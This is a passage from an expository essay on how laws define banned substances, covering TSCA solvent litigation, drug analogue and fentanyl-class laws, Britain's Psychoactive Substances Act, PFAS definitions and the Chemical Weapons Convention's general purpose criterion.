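Industry complains that EPA exaggerates the risks behind these rules and ignores what employers and other regulators already do about them. In *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA Fifth Circuit*, filed against the asbestos rule, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes TSCA as a law for filling limited gaps left by other statutes and argues that EPA arbitrarily discounted the workplace controls that reduce exposure. The argument about workplace controls has some force for a chlorine plant with trained staff and sealed equipment, but it is weaker for a small workshop, where an employer may not supply respirators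 or check that anyone wears them.

The two sides also disagree about whether EPA should judge each use of a chemical separately or the chemical as a whole. For each of the four solvents, EPA had replaced separate judgements with a single finding. Companies object that EPA thereby condemns safe uses along with dangerous ones. Supporters reply that a person may be exposed to the same solvent at work, at home and in drinking water, so exposures that seem tolerable separately could be harmful together. In a brief published by the California Attorney General, a group of states defended the trichloroethylene rule for addressing the risk from the chemical "as a whole", and described the costs that the solvent imposes on them and their residents.

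After the change of administration in January 2025, EPA began to side with industry on some of these questions. In May it told the Fifth Circuit that it would no longer defend two positions in its methylene chloride brief, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). In June it said it would reconsider the asbestos rule, then dropped the plan within weeks. In July it asked for comments on whether to change the perchloroethylene rule, and during the year it repeatedly postponed the workplace conditions for the exempted uses of trichloroethylene.

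In September 2025 EPA proposed changing its risk evaluation procedure. The agency would again judge each condition of use separately, take account of the protective equipment workers actually use, and have more freedom to leave some uses out of an evaluation. These changes do not require an amendment to TSCA, so two administrations applying the same "unreasonable risk" standard could reach different answers about the same solvent by counting exposure differently.

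EPA still defended most of the methylene chloride rule when the Fifth Circuit heard the case in June 2025. Judge Edith Jones called the rule "a very, very, very stringent regulation" (Borst 2025, *Judges grill Trump admin over ‘blurry’ defense of toxics rule*). The court unanimously canceled the rule in September 2026, and Jones notes that it also rejected a separate challenge by the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

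The ruling helps test the explanations for EPA's earlier failures. By 2026 Congress had repealed the least-burdensome requirement, and EPA no longer had to weigh costs when it judged the risk, yet it still lost. Bergeson reports that the court stressed the substantial evidence test and held that EPA could not dismiss information in the record without a robust justification. This supports the view that the burden of proof mattered more than the repealed requirement. A simpler explanation is also consistent with the ruling: the Fifth Circuit may just be more likely to rule against EPA. It decided both this case and the asbestos case, while the Second Circuit upheld the narrower rule of 2019. Either way, the rules for the other three solvents are now more vulnerable, because EPA assessed those chemicals in much the same way.

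TSCA also lets people outside EPA invoke the general test. Under section 21, anyone may petition EPA for a rule and sue if it refuses. Opponents of adding fluoride to drinking water did so, and a district judge found that the practice posed an unreasonable risk and ordered EPA to regulate it. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* reports that an appeals court cancelled that order in May 2026 without deciding whether fluoride is dangerous at the level in question, 0.7 milligrams per litre. The general test was broad enough for a court to consider a substance that towns add to their water to protect teeth, which a list of industrial poisons written in 1976 would probably not have included.

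Congress has been considering whether to amend the Act again. One practical reason to do so in 2026 was that the 2016 amendments let EPA charge companies fees for its reviews only until the end of that September. Chemical companies complain that EPA takes too long to review new chemicals, and GAO confirmed in 2023 that EPA had missed most of its deadlines for these reviews too. Environmental groups fear that a bill to speed up reviews would also weaken them. In August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate not to pass an overhaul that they said would expose children to more toxic chemicals, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

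Clean Water Action's campaign page *Protect the Toxic Substances Control Act from the Chemical Lobby* argues that the 2016 law is working and cites the bans on trichloroethylene and methylene chloride as evidence. The methylene chloride ban no longer holds, except for the 2019 ban on consumer paint strippers. Aidala (2026) reports in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in November. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again under committee chairs who are likely to be less sympathetic to industry.

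## Can a definition by structure or effect keep up with substitutes?

When a law bans a product by name, its makers can change the product. A company that loses one solvent will look for another, which may be just as harmful. Sellers of recreational drugs make such changes deliberately. Altering a few atoms in a banned molecule can produce a new one that affects users in much the same way but isn't on any list. Legislators have responded by banning whole families of substances, defined either by their structure (how the atoms are arranged) or by their effect on people.

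### Listing drugs one at a time

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, covers drugs, such as heroin, that have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. People may lawfully make or possess them only for approved research. Drugs on Schedules II to V have medical uses and carry progressively lower risks. Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid that doctors use for pain, is on Schedule II, and cough medicines with a little codeine are on Schedule V.

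The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that Congress can list a drug by passing a law, and that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can do so through formal rulemaking. DEA normally needs a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department first, which gives sellers time to profit from a new drug. Congress therefore added a quicker listing power in 1984. DEA can temporarily put a drug on Schedule I to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, after considering how people have abused it, how widely, and with what risk to public health (Drug Policy Facts' *Temporary Scheduling Authority of the US Attorney General and the DEA*). It must publish a notice and wait 30 days. The listing then lasts two years, and PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §811* notes that DEA can extend it by a year while it works on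 a permanent listing. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991.

Thirty days is much shorter than the six or eight years that EPA may spend on a chemical. But DEA can list a molecule only after identifying it, and by then people have been taking it. Makers also learn from the notice which molecule to abandon.

### "Substantially similar"

Congress tried to get ahead of the chemists with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Courts must treat an "analogue" as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it, even though nobody has listed it. The definition has three parts:

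- The substance has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug on Schedule I or II.
- It has a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug.
- The person dealing in it claims or intends that it has such an effect.

The word "or" comes before the last of the three parts, so on a literal reading any one of them would be enough. A strong caffeine tablet might then qualify as an analogue of a listed stimulant. Most courts avoid this by requiring both a similar structure and a similar effect, real or claimed.

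Even on that reading the Act is hard to apply. Chemists have no agreed measure of whether two molecules are "substantially similar." In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado held that the Act was too vague to apply to AET, a stimulant once sold as an antidepressant, because experts disagreed about whether its structure was close enough to those of listed drugs. Effect can be just as hard to prove, since new street drugs have usually had no clinical trials. A conviction also does not add the drug to a list, so prosecutors have to prove similarity again in the next case. DEA has acknowledged that treating a drug as an analogue may control it less effectively than listing it.

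Sellers also tried to use the Act's reference to human consumption to avoid its reach. Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine. The store paid $15 a gram and charged its customers $30 to $70. Many of the packets carried the words "not for human consumption", or a statement that they contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. But McFadden had compared the products to cocaine and crystal meth when selling them to the store's owner.

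In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove the defendant knew the substance was a controlled one. They can show that he knew it was illegal under the drug schedules or the Analogue Act, even if he didn't know which drug it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The trial judge had told the jury, in effect, that it needed to find only that McFadden had knowingly distributed a substance with effects like those of a controlled drug and had meant people to consume it. The jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had affected the verdict.

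Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. The answer is hydrocodone, but even a lawyer could get this wrong, though both are common medicines. A shopkeeper can hardly be expected to know the status of a powder invented last year.

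McFadden had also argued that the Act was unconstitutionally vague if it did not require more knowledge. The Court replied that requiring proof of knowledge reduces vagueness. So the Act's general wording stands, but prosecutors have to prove more about the defendant's state of mind than they would if guilt depended only on what was in the packet. The labels probably don't help sellers much under this rule, because a person who copies phrases from the Analogue Act has evidently heard of it.

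### Banning the fentanyl family

Fentanyl's chemical relatives were a severe test of this arrangement. Before 2018, prosecutors could bring charges over an unlisted relative only by treating it as an analogue. On February 6, 2018, DEA used its temporary listing power in a new way, to list a class of "fentanyl-related substances" defined by chemical structure. Congress extended the order several times and made the listing permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act.

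The Act treats fentanyl as a molecule with replaceable parts. A substance belongs to the class if a chemist could get to it from fentanyl by one or more of five changes:

1. replacing the ring at one end of the molecule (the phenyl ring) with any other single ring
2. attaching certain groups of atoms to that end of the molecule
3. attaching certain groups to the central piperidine ring
4. replacing a further ring, the aniline ring, with another aromatic ring
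5. replacing the propionyl group, a short chain beside the aniline ring, with another group of the same general type

A laboratory can answer these questions from the structure alone, without knowing the substance's effects, and a jury doesn't have to decide how much similarity is enough. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances that fit, which gives chemists and the police some warning, but under the Act a substance missing from the list is still illegal if it meets the definition.

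The Congressional Research Service reports that the class contains thousands of chemicals and that the effects of many are unknown. This seems to be why DEA did not permanently control the whole class by regulation, which would have required evidence about the substances. Congress needed no such evidence. Structure is only a proxy for danger, and critics argue that the definition covers substances with no effect at all. It also misses opioids that are not chemically related to fentanyl, such as the nitazene family of synthetic opioids, and relatives of fentanyl with a change other than the five it lists.

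A 2019 bill would have solved the second problem by listing "mu opioid receptor agonists", meaning drugs that activate the receptor through which opioids work. That would have covered nitazenes and any other drug with the same action, whatever its chemical structure. But morphine works this way too, so the bill would also have needed exceptions for ordinary painkillers.

Congress made a few adjustments to address over-inclusion. A substance already listed individually on a schedule stays there, so hospitals can still use fentanyl itself. The Act also makes it easier to research all Schedule I drugs, not just those in this class. Scientists who have federal funding or permission to test a drug on people can start 30 days after notifying DEA if they already hold a suitable registration. If they don't, DEA has 45 days to register them or begin proceedings to refuse.

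Several rival bills would have provided a fast way to remove a substance that turns out to be harmless, but Congress left this out. DEA can still remove one through its usual procedure. Until it does, some offences involving that substance carry mandatory minimum prison sentences. A person caught with a fentanyl-related substance may not know what it is because, according to DEA, dealers often disguise these substances as more familiar opioids.

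### Britain bans the effect

The United Kingdom went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. Until then it had relied mainly on the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which lists drugs in classes A, B and C by how harmful they are. Shops openly sold unlisted substitutes as "legal highs". In *Chapman & Ors, R v* (2017), the Court of Appeal said that adding drugs to the 1971 list was a cumbersome process that encouraged makers to develop new drugs or slightly alter old ones.

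The 2016 Act covers any substance that can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine and tobacco, caffeine, food, medicines, and drugs that the 1971 Act already controls. Ministers can add exemptions after consulting their expert advisers, if both houses of Parliament approve. This reverses the usual listing power, so a new substance that meets the definition is illegal to sell until it is exempted.

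Without a further limit, the ban would have covered glue, solvents and the gas in whipped cream dispensers. Parliament therefore made supply an offence only if the supplier knows that someone will consume the substance for its psychoactive effects, or is reckless about whether they will. Selling glue to a carpenter, for example, is lawful. The maximum sentence for supply is seven years. Possession for personal use is an offence only in prison.

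The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared conditions before and after the ban:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 to 59 who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year, England and Wales | 0.7%, or 244,000 (2015/16) | 0.4%, or 143,000 (2016/17) |
| People aged 16 to 24 who had done so | 2.6%, or 162,000 | 1.2%, or 75,000 |
| Users who last got theirs from a shop | 25% | 13%, in a survey that now included laughing gas |
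| New substances that a Home Office laboratory programme found in Britain for the first time | 8 | 8 |

Within six months, 31 specialist shops had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the substances. Police had made 492 arrests by the end of 2016, and there were around 270 prosecutions and 170 sentences in the period the review covered. The National Crime Agency thought 104 British websites were selling the substances. Of these, 19 were still active when the ban began, and three of those remained in August 2017.

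The Act's clearest success is the end of open sales, though some of the credit belongs to Scottish police, who had largely shut down the shop trade there under older laws in October 2015. The Act probably also caused most of the fall in use. Overall drug use did not fall, so a general decline doesn't explain the drop. Underreporting is also unlikely, because the drop came among people who also used other illegal drugs and had little reason to start hiding only these substances from a survey. But the survey covers households, so it misses most prisoners and homeless people. In prisons, where synthetic cannabinoids were already widespread, use continued or increased. Elsewhere, street dealers who already sold heroin and crack began selling them too. Deaths linked to the new substances fell in England and Wales but rose sharply in Scotland.

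One of the Act's aims was to end the "cat and mouse" game of new drugs appearing as the government banned old ones. The review could not show that it had. The count of eight proves little either way, because it is small and the programme changed where it took its samples. A Welsh testing project found 12 kinds of synthetic cannabinoid in the year after the ban, down from 46 in the year before, although a new listing under the 1971 Act may account for some of the drop. The Home Office suggested that makers might keep inventing new drugs because they sell to many countries, most of which still use lists, and because penalties are heavier under Britain's 1971 Act than under the 2016 Act.

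The government kept using the older list, and by November 2017 it had moved a large group of synthetic cannabinoids, then 29 other drugs, then one more from the general ban to the 1971 Act. It used the 2016 Act to stop sales at once and the 1971 Act to control substances it later judged more harmful. The two laws sometimes conflicted. In December 2016 the government's advisers recommended a temporary listing under the 1971 Act for several drugs, including the opioid U-47,700. The minister refused because temporary listing carries no possession offence, so prisoners could no longer have been punished for possessing the drugs, as they could under the 2016 Act.

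Under a definition by effect, prosecutors still need chemical evidence for each new compound. A laboratory has to match the seized substance to a reference sample, and if nobody has tested that compound before, the police must commission tests to show that it is psychoactive. Defendants in several cases argued that test-tube results could not prove what a synthetic cannabinoid does to a person, but the courts rejected the argument.

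### The laughing gas cases

The 2016 Act was hardest to apply to nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which is an anaesthetic, a propellant for whipped cream, a fuel additive for racing cars and a popular party drug. In August 2017, judges in Southwark and Taunton ruled that it was a medicine and so exempt, and the defendants went free. Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion* called the result "a legal lottery", because other courts had been convicting people for selling the same gas.

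The Court of Appeal settled the point that autumn, when four people challenged their convictions in *Chapman*. Police had found 13,800 canisters in a storage unit belonging to one of them, and the jury did not believe his claim that they were for his catering business. The four now argued that nitrous oxide has obvious medical uses and is therefore an exempt medicine whoever has it. The court disagreed because Parliament had taken its definition of a medicine from European law, under which a product must benefit health and courts must consider each product's circumstances. The same gas could be a medicine in a dentist's surgery and a psychoactive substance in a balloon at a festival. These canisters had been made for cream and were going to people who wanted to get high, so the exemption did not apply. In 2018 the same court also rejected the argument that the gas was not psychoactive within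 the meaning of the Act.

The general ban therefore covered the gas but had little visible effect on its use. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (2023), in *Nitrous oxide*, reported that 9.0% of people aged 16 to 24 had used it in 2016/17, and that the figure stayed just below that until 2020. It had fallen to 3.9% by 2021/22, after the pandemic. Suppliers had begun selling canisters holding up to 2 kilograms, enough for about 500 small balloons, and doctors were seeing more nerve damage in heavy users. Courts in England and Wales recorded only 49 convictions under the whole Act in 2021.

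The Council, which advises ministers on drugs, nevertheless recommended leaving the gas under the 2016 Act. It thought the harms too small to justify the penalties in the 1971 Act, and warned that listing could burden hospitals, caterers and manufacturers. Ministers listed it anyway, and the government circular *Control of nitrous oxide under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* (2023) gives their reasons, including use by children, the risk of nerve damage, and anecdotal reports of litter and people driving under the influence. Since November 8, 2023, nitrous oxide has been a class C drug, and possessing it to get high is a crime.

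But a list entry for "nitrous oxide" covers the substance whatever its use, so on its own it would have criminalised pastry chefs who use the gas. The government had to write an exemption for anyone who does not intend "wrongful inhalation", meaning inhalation that is neither medical, dental nor accidental. Suppliers must also take reasonable steps to check that their customers have a legitimate use. The new rule therefore depends on purpose, as the old one did. One difference is who has to prove that purpose. In *Chapman*, the prosecution had to disprove the claim that the gas was for catering, whereas under the circular, a person found with the gas is expected to show that they had it for a lawful purpose.

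### Forever chemicals

Industrial chemicals raise the same problem as recreational drugs. Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are synthetic chemicals that break down extremely slowly because their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing, medical devices and electronics. Some can cause cancer or impair fertility.

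Regulators began with the best known ones. In 2006 the main manufacturers agreed with EPA to stop using PFOA by 2015. PFOA, which they needed to make non-stick coatings, has a chain of eight carbon atoms. DuPont replaced it with GenX, a related chemical with a shorter molecule. GenX later turned up in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, a source of drinking water, and EPA concluded from animal studies that it could harm the liver. GenX was legal and probably less likely than PFOA to build up in the body, but it was still a persistent chemical.

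European regulators call this "regrettable substitution". They had also been restricting PFAS one at a time or in small groups. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) found that the EU had been among the first to act against harmful PFAS but had left many unregulated. About 10,000 exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them. At the pace of the early restrictions, companies would always move to a new substitute before regulators had finished studying the last one.

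Both EPA and the EU have therefore written definitions by structure, but they drew the boundary in different places:

| | EPA's reporting rule of 2023 | The EU's proposed general restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Two neighbouring carbon atoms, one with at least two fluorine atoms and the other with at least one; or either of two less common patterns | At least one fully fluorinated carbon atom, except in a few groups that break down completely |
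| Substances covered | At least 1,462 | More than 10,000 |
| Legal effect | Companies must report to EPA what they made or imported | Companies may not make or sell them, apart from exempted uses |

The counts make the definitions look more different than they are. EPA counted substances that companies had put on the American market or reported to it, while the European figure includes thousands that exist only in small quantities or on paper. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, explains that the proposal also covers PFAS that nobody has made yet. The law firm CMS puts the total at around 14,000 in *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, but any such number is an estimate because the class has no fixed membership.

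Still, the difference in wording matters for particular chemicals. Trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent compound that forms when some refrigerants and pesticides break down, has a single fluorinated carbon, so it is a PFAS under the European definition but not under EPA's. The same is true of the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac), which few people would call an industrial pollutant. A definition wide enough to cover the small persistent molecules also covers many medicines.

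The European proposal accounts for this by exempting the active ingredients of medicines and pesticides, which other EU laws already regulate. It excludes firefighting foams because the European Commission restricted them separately in October 2025. It also allows extra years to find alternatives for many other uses, on the grounds that an immediate ban would do more harm than good (SpecialChem, *ECHA supports EU-wide restriction on PFAS*, 2026).

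Working out these exemptions has taken much longer than writing the definition. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway submitted the proposal in January 2023 under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. The consultation that followed drew more than 5,600 comments (De la Flor Tejero, 2026, *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*). The five countries had assessed 14 sectors in detail and had to add eight more in a revised report in June 2025. EPA has had a similar experience with a rule that only requires reporting. In November 2025 it proposed to exempt importers of finished goods and anyone whose products contain no more than 0.1% PFAS.

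The European proposal is not yet law. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee agreed in its March 2026 opinion that the risks justify restricting PFAS as a group, according to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*. The agency's economic committee adopted its opinion on November 19, nearly five and a half years after the countries registered their plan (Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*). Boursorama expects legislation in early 2027 (*Polluants éternels*, 2026). The Commission still has to draft it and win the support of the member states, which can change the exemptions.

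A definition that covers every future substitute also gives inspectors far more substances to look for. The Court of Auditors found that a third of EU countries do not check compliance with existing PFAS restrictions.

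## How does a ban defined by purpose work in the chemical weapons treaty?

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 wrote a general definition of what is illegal and a much narrower list of what inspectors check, because no inspectorate could check every chemical that might poison somebody. People have since killed with unlisted chemicals, but the member countries have never had to amend the definition.

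The definition follows a model from the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Under Article I, quoted in *Biological Weapons*, a page from the UN disarmament centre UNRCPD, countries promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes. The article names no specific germs, and it covers engineered organisms without amendment, though genetic engineering barely existed in 1972. The convention has 189 member countries, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*.

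### Banned unless the purpose is a permitted one

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW, administers the later treaty from The Hague. Article II of that treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes. This covers nerve gas, but also weedkiller, morphine and chlorine. All toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. Article II permits four kinds of purpose:

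- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not depend on using a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, "including domestic riot control purposes"

Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion, although the phrase does not appear in the treaty. A defence laboratory that keeps a few grams of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks meets both of the rule's conditions. If it keeps ten tonnes, it fails the second, even if its director says the sarin is all for testing masks, because testing does not require that much. An army can store poisonous rocket fuel under the third heading because it keeps the fuel to power rockets. Police can fire tear gas at rioters under the fourth, but Article I forbids soldiers to use the same gas as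 a method of warfare.

*What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the arms control blog The Trench, points out that prohibition is the default, so a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its purpose is permitted. The Atomic Energy Act's "principal purpose" test starts from the opposite default.

Article II also covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with them. Each counts as a chemical weapon on its own, so a country cannot escape the ban by storing empty shells apart from the chemicals.

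### What the list is for

The treaty lists chemicals in three Schedules, which identify the chemicals that countries must declare and open to routine inspection. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria for each Schedule and states that the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

| | Examples | Grounds for listing | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard, ricin | Past use as a weapon or a high potential for it, with little or no peaceful use | Production only in small amounts, under strict supervision |
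| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | A significant risk, and no large commercial production for peaceful purposes | Declarations, inspections and limits on transfers |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Past use as a weapon or some other risk, but possibly large commercial production | Lighter declarations and inspections |

The United Kingdom's *The Comprehensive Nature of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), a paper for the treaty's first review conference, explains why the negotiators defined the ban by purpose but used lists for inspections. They wanted the ban to cover weapons that somebody might invent later as well as those already known, and a definition by chemical structure would have become outdated as technology advanced. For inspections, a list long enough to give full confidence would have brought in every plant able to make a weapon or its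 ingredients, which would have overwhelmed the OPCW, governments and the chemical industry. The Schedules therefore cover only the chemicals that most deserve scrutiny.

This arrangement makes omissions less serious than they are in a list of banned drugs. A poison missing from the Schedules is still illegal to make as a weapon, but inspectors are less likely to find it. The Schedules can also include chemicals with large peaceful uses, because Schedule 3 subjects their makers to paperwork and inspections rather than a ban.

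The two jobs overlap in a few places. For example, a riot control agent cannot be a chemical on any Schedule, so adding tear gas to a Schedule would stop the police from relying on that category. The definition of a production facility combines the list with a general test. It covers plants built since 1946 to make Schedule 1 chemicals, and plants for any other potential weapon that has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned.

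### Chlorine in Syria

Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, but it is not on any Schedule. According to The Trench, none of the negotiators in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed that anyone would choose it as a weapon again. Listing it would also have been impractical, because the world produces and uses more than 55 million tonnes a year, far too much for inspectors to track.

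The negotiators were wrong about chlorine, but their definition still covered it. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile. Reports of chlorine attacks began the next year. After an attack on the town of Douma on April 7, 2018, people again asked whether chlorine was really a chemical weapon, since it was not on the list. The Trench answered that it is one whenever somebody releases it to hurt people. In January 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on Douma, killing 43 people.

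The investigators took almost five years to reach that conclusion because they had to establish what had happened and who had done it. Chlorine is also used to purify water, but dropping it on an apartment building left little doubt about the purpose. The general purpose criterion is easiest to apply after an attack, when the use itself is evidence of intent.

Syria under Bashar al-Assad also hid weapons that it was clearly required to declare. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of these weapons, all aerial bombs, in August 2026, after Assad's fall. Better treaty wording would not have exposed them, because declarations depend on governments telling the truth.

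### Adding the Novichoks

The Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, were not on the Schedules when the Convention took effect in 1997. Pearson (2002), in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, rejected some people's view that this left a gap, because the ban covers all toxic chemicals and the Schedules were never meant to be complete.

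In March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. A second poisoning with the same chemical in June killed one person. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Both countries could tell that the poisoning was illegal without consulting the Schedules, but the attack persuaded governments to update them for the first time.

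The Convention gives member countries a form of listing power, because they can change the Schedules through a simpler procedure than the one for amending the articles, including Article II. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member countries, recommends a change, which takes effect if no country objects within 90 days. If a country objects, the conference of all member countries decides. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how two rival proposals went through this procedure.

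The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of chemicals, each with a common core and four variable positions. Kelle calculates in a footnote how many molecules this covers. Two of the positions can each hold a hydrogen atom or any of the 879 possible chains of one to ten carbon atoms, which gives 880 choices for each. The other two positions hold a pair of chains, with 386,760 possible pairs. Multiplying 880 by 880 by 386,760 gives about 300 billion molecules, before counting chains that form rings. The entry defines the chemicals by structure, as the American definition of the fentanyl family does, and critics made the same two complaints about it. They said that some members of the families might not be very toxic and that two families might not be enough.

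Russia proposed five narrower groups of chemicals. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia first objected to the rival proposal, then changed its position when other countries accepted Russia's. It had to drop one group of 14 structures, which the OPCW's director-general had found did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on November 27, 2019. The changes took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack, on June 7, 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

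The change affected how compliance was checked, since Novichoks were already illegal as weapons. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set out what governments now had to declare and open to inspectors.

In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. The OPCW reported that it shared structural features with two of the new entries but fell under neither. The new entries included a family of 300 billion molecules, yet a closely related agent that they didn't cover was used within three months of their taking effect. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long and sophisticated. The general purpose criterion covered the new agent immediately, as it had covered the one used in Salisbury.

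### Knockout gas for the police

The criterion helped less in a dispute about one of the permitted purposes. "Law enforcement including domestic riot control" suggests that the police can use toxic chemicals for purposes other than riot control, but Article II does not specify which chemicals or how dangerous they can be. Some governments were interested in drugs that act on the central nervous system and might make a hostage-taker unconscious.

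In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of opioids into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding about 800 hostages. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. If the operation counted as law enforcement, Russia could argue that the treaty permitted its purpose, but opponents could reply that a chemical so likely to kill hostages was not of a type suited to law enforcement. Weeks before the siege, at a workshop in Bratislava, Pearson had reported concern that unchecked work on such "non-lethal weapons" could seriously erode the treaty.

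The member countries took until December 2021 to settle the question. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) states that using these chemicals as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) says that Australia, the United States and Switzerland initiated the decision, after years of Swiss work on the subject.

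The argument depends on dose. OPCW (2021) explains that fentanyl and similar drugs are considered safe under controlled medical conditions, but can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. An anaesthetist adjusts the dose for one patient and watches their breathing. An aerosol spreads unevenly through a building, people vary in how strongly they react, and the police need it to work fast. The amount needed to stop a gunman at the back of a hall may therefore kill a child near the vent. Tear gas is different because it mainly causes irritation of the eyes and airways that soon passes.

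The conference interpreted "law enforcement" without amending the treaty or adding anything to the Schedules. In effect, the members used a vote to make a general principle more specific. The decision did not affect the use of the same drugs in hospitals or for other permitted purposes. The conference also acknowledged that its understanding depended on the current state of science, and asked the OPCW's scientific advisers to keep reviewing the subject.

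The US government's *Condition 10(C) Report* records 85 votes for the decision and 10 against, and says that the American effort was partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision contradicted the Convention and did not spell out which chemicals it banned, according to the Russian news agency TASS. He put the number of such substances at about 10,000, many with uses in farming and medicine. But the decision restricts only what police forces spray, so it does not affect drug companies. Shulgin was right, though, that the decision includes no list, and people could still dispute whether a new chemical acts "primarily" on the central nervous system.

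The Law in Action blog post *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that the ten opponents may not feel bound by the understanding. All members could next have reaffirmed it at the review conference of May 2023, but that conference ended without an agreed final document.

### A burned thumb in Pennsylvania

The Convention binds countries, and each must pass its own laws to bind the people in it. In 1998 the US Congress did this by copying the treaty's definition almost word for word into a criminal statute. Prosecutors later applied that definition to a family quarrel, in a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Bond v. United States* (2014).

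Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought a second chemical on Amazon, and spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob on at least 24 occasions, hoping to give her a rash. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes touched them only once, getting a minor burn on her thumb that she rinsed with water. The local police did nothing, but postal inspectors put up cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon, and she was sentenced to six years in prison.

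Read literally, the statute covered the conduct, because both chemicals could kill in a high enough dose and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. All nine justices nevertheless voted to reverse the conviction on the chemical weapons charges, though for different reasons.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that the statute did not cover what Bond had done. American states normally deal with local assaults, and the Court would not assume that Congress meant to take over that job without saying so clearly. Roberts also argued that nobody would ordinarily call a chemical on a doorknob a chemical weapon. On the government's reading, a parent who thought of killing the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. The same two chemicals Bond used might be chemical weapons if somebody put them in a city's water supply, so the answer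 depended on both the substance and the circumstances.

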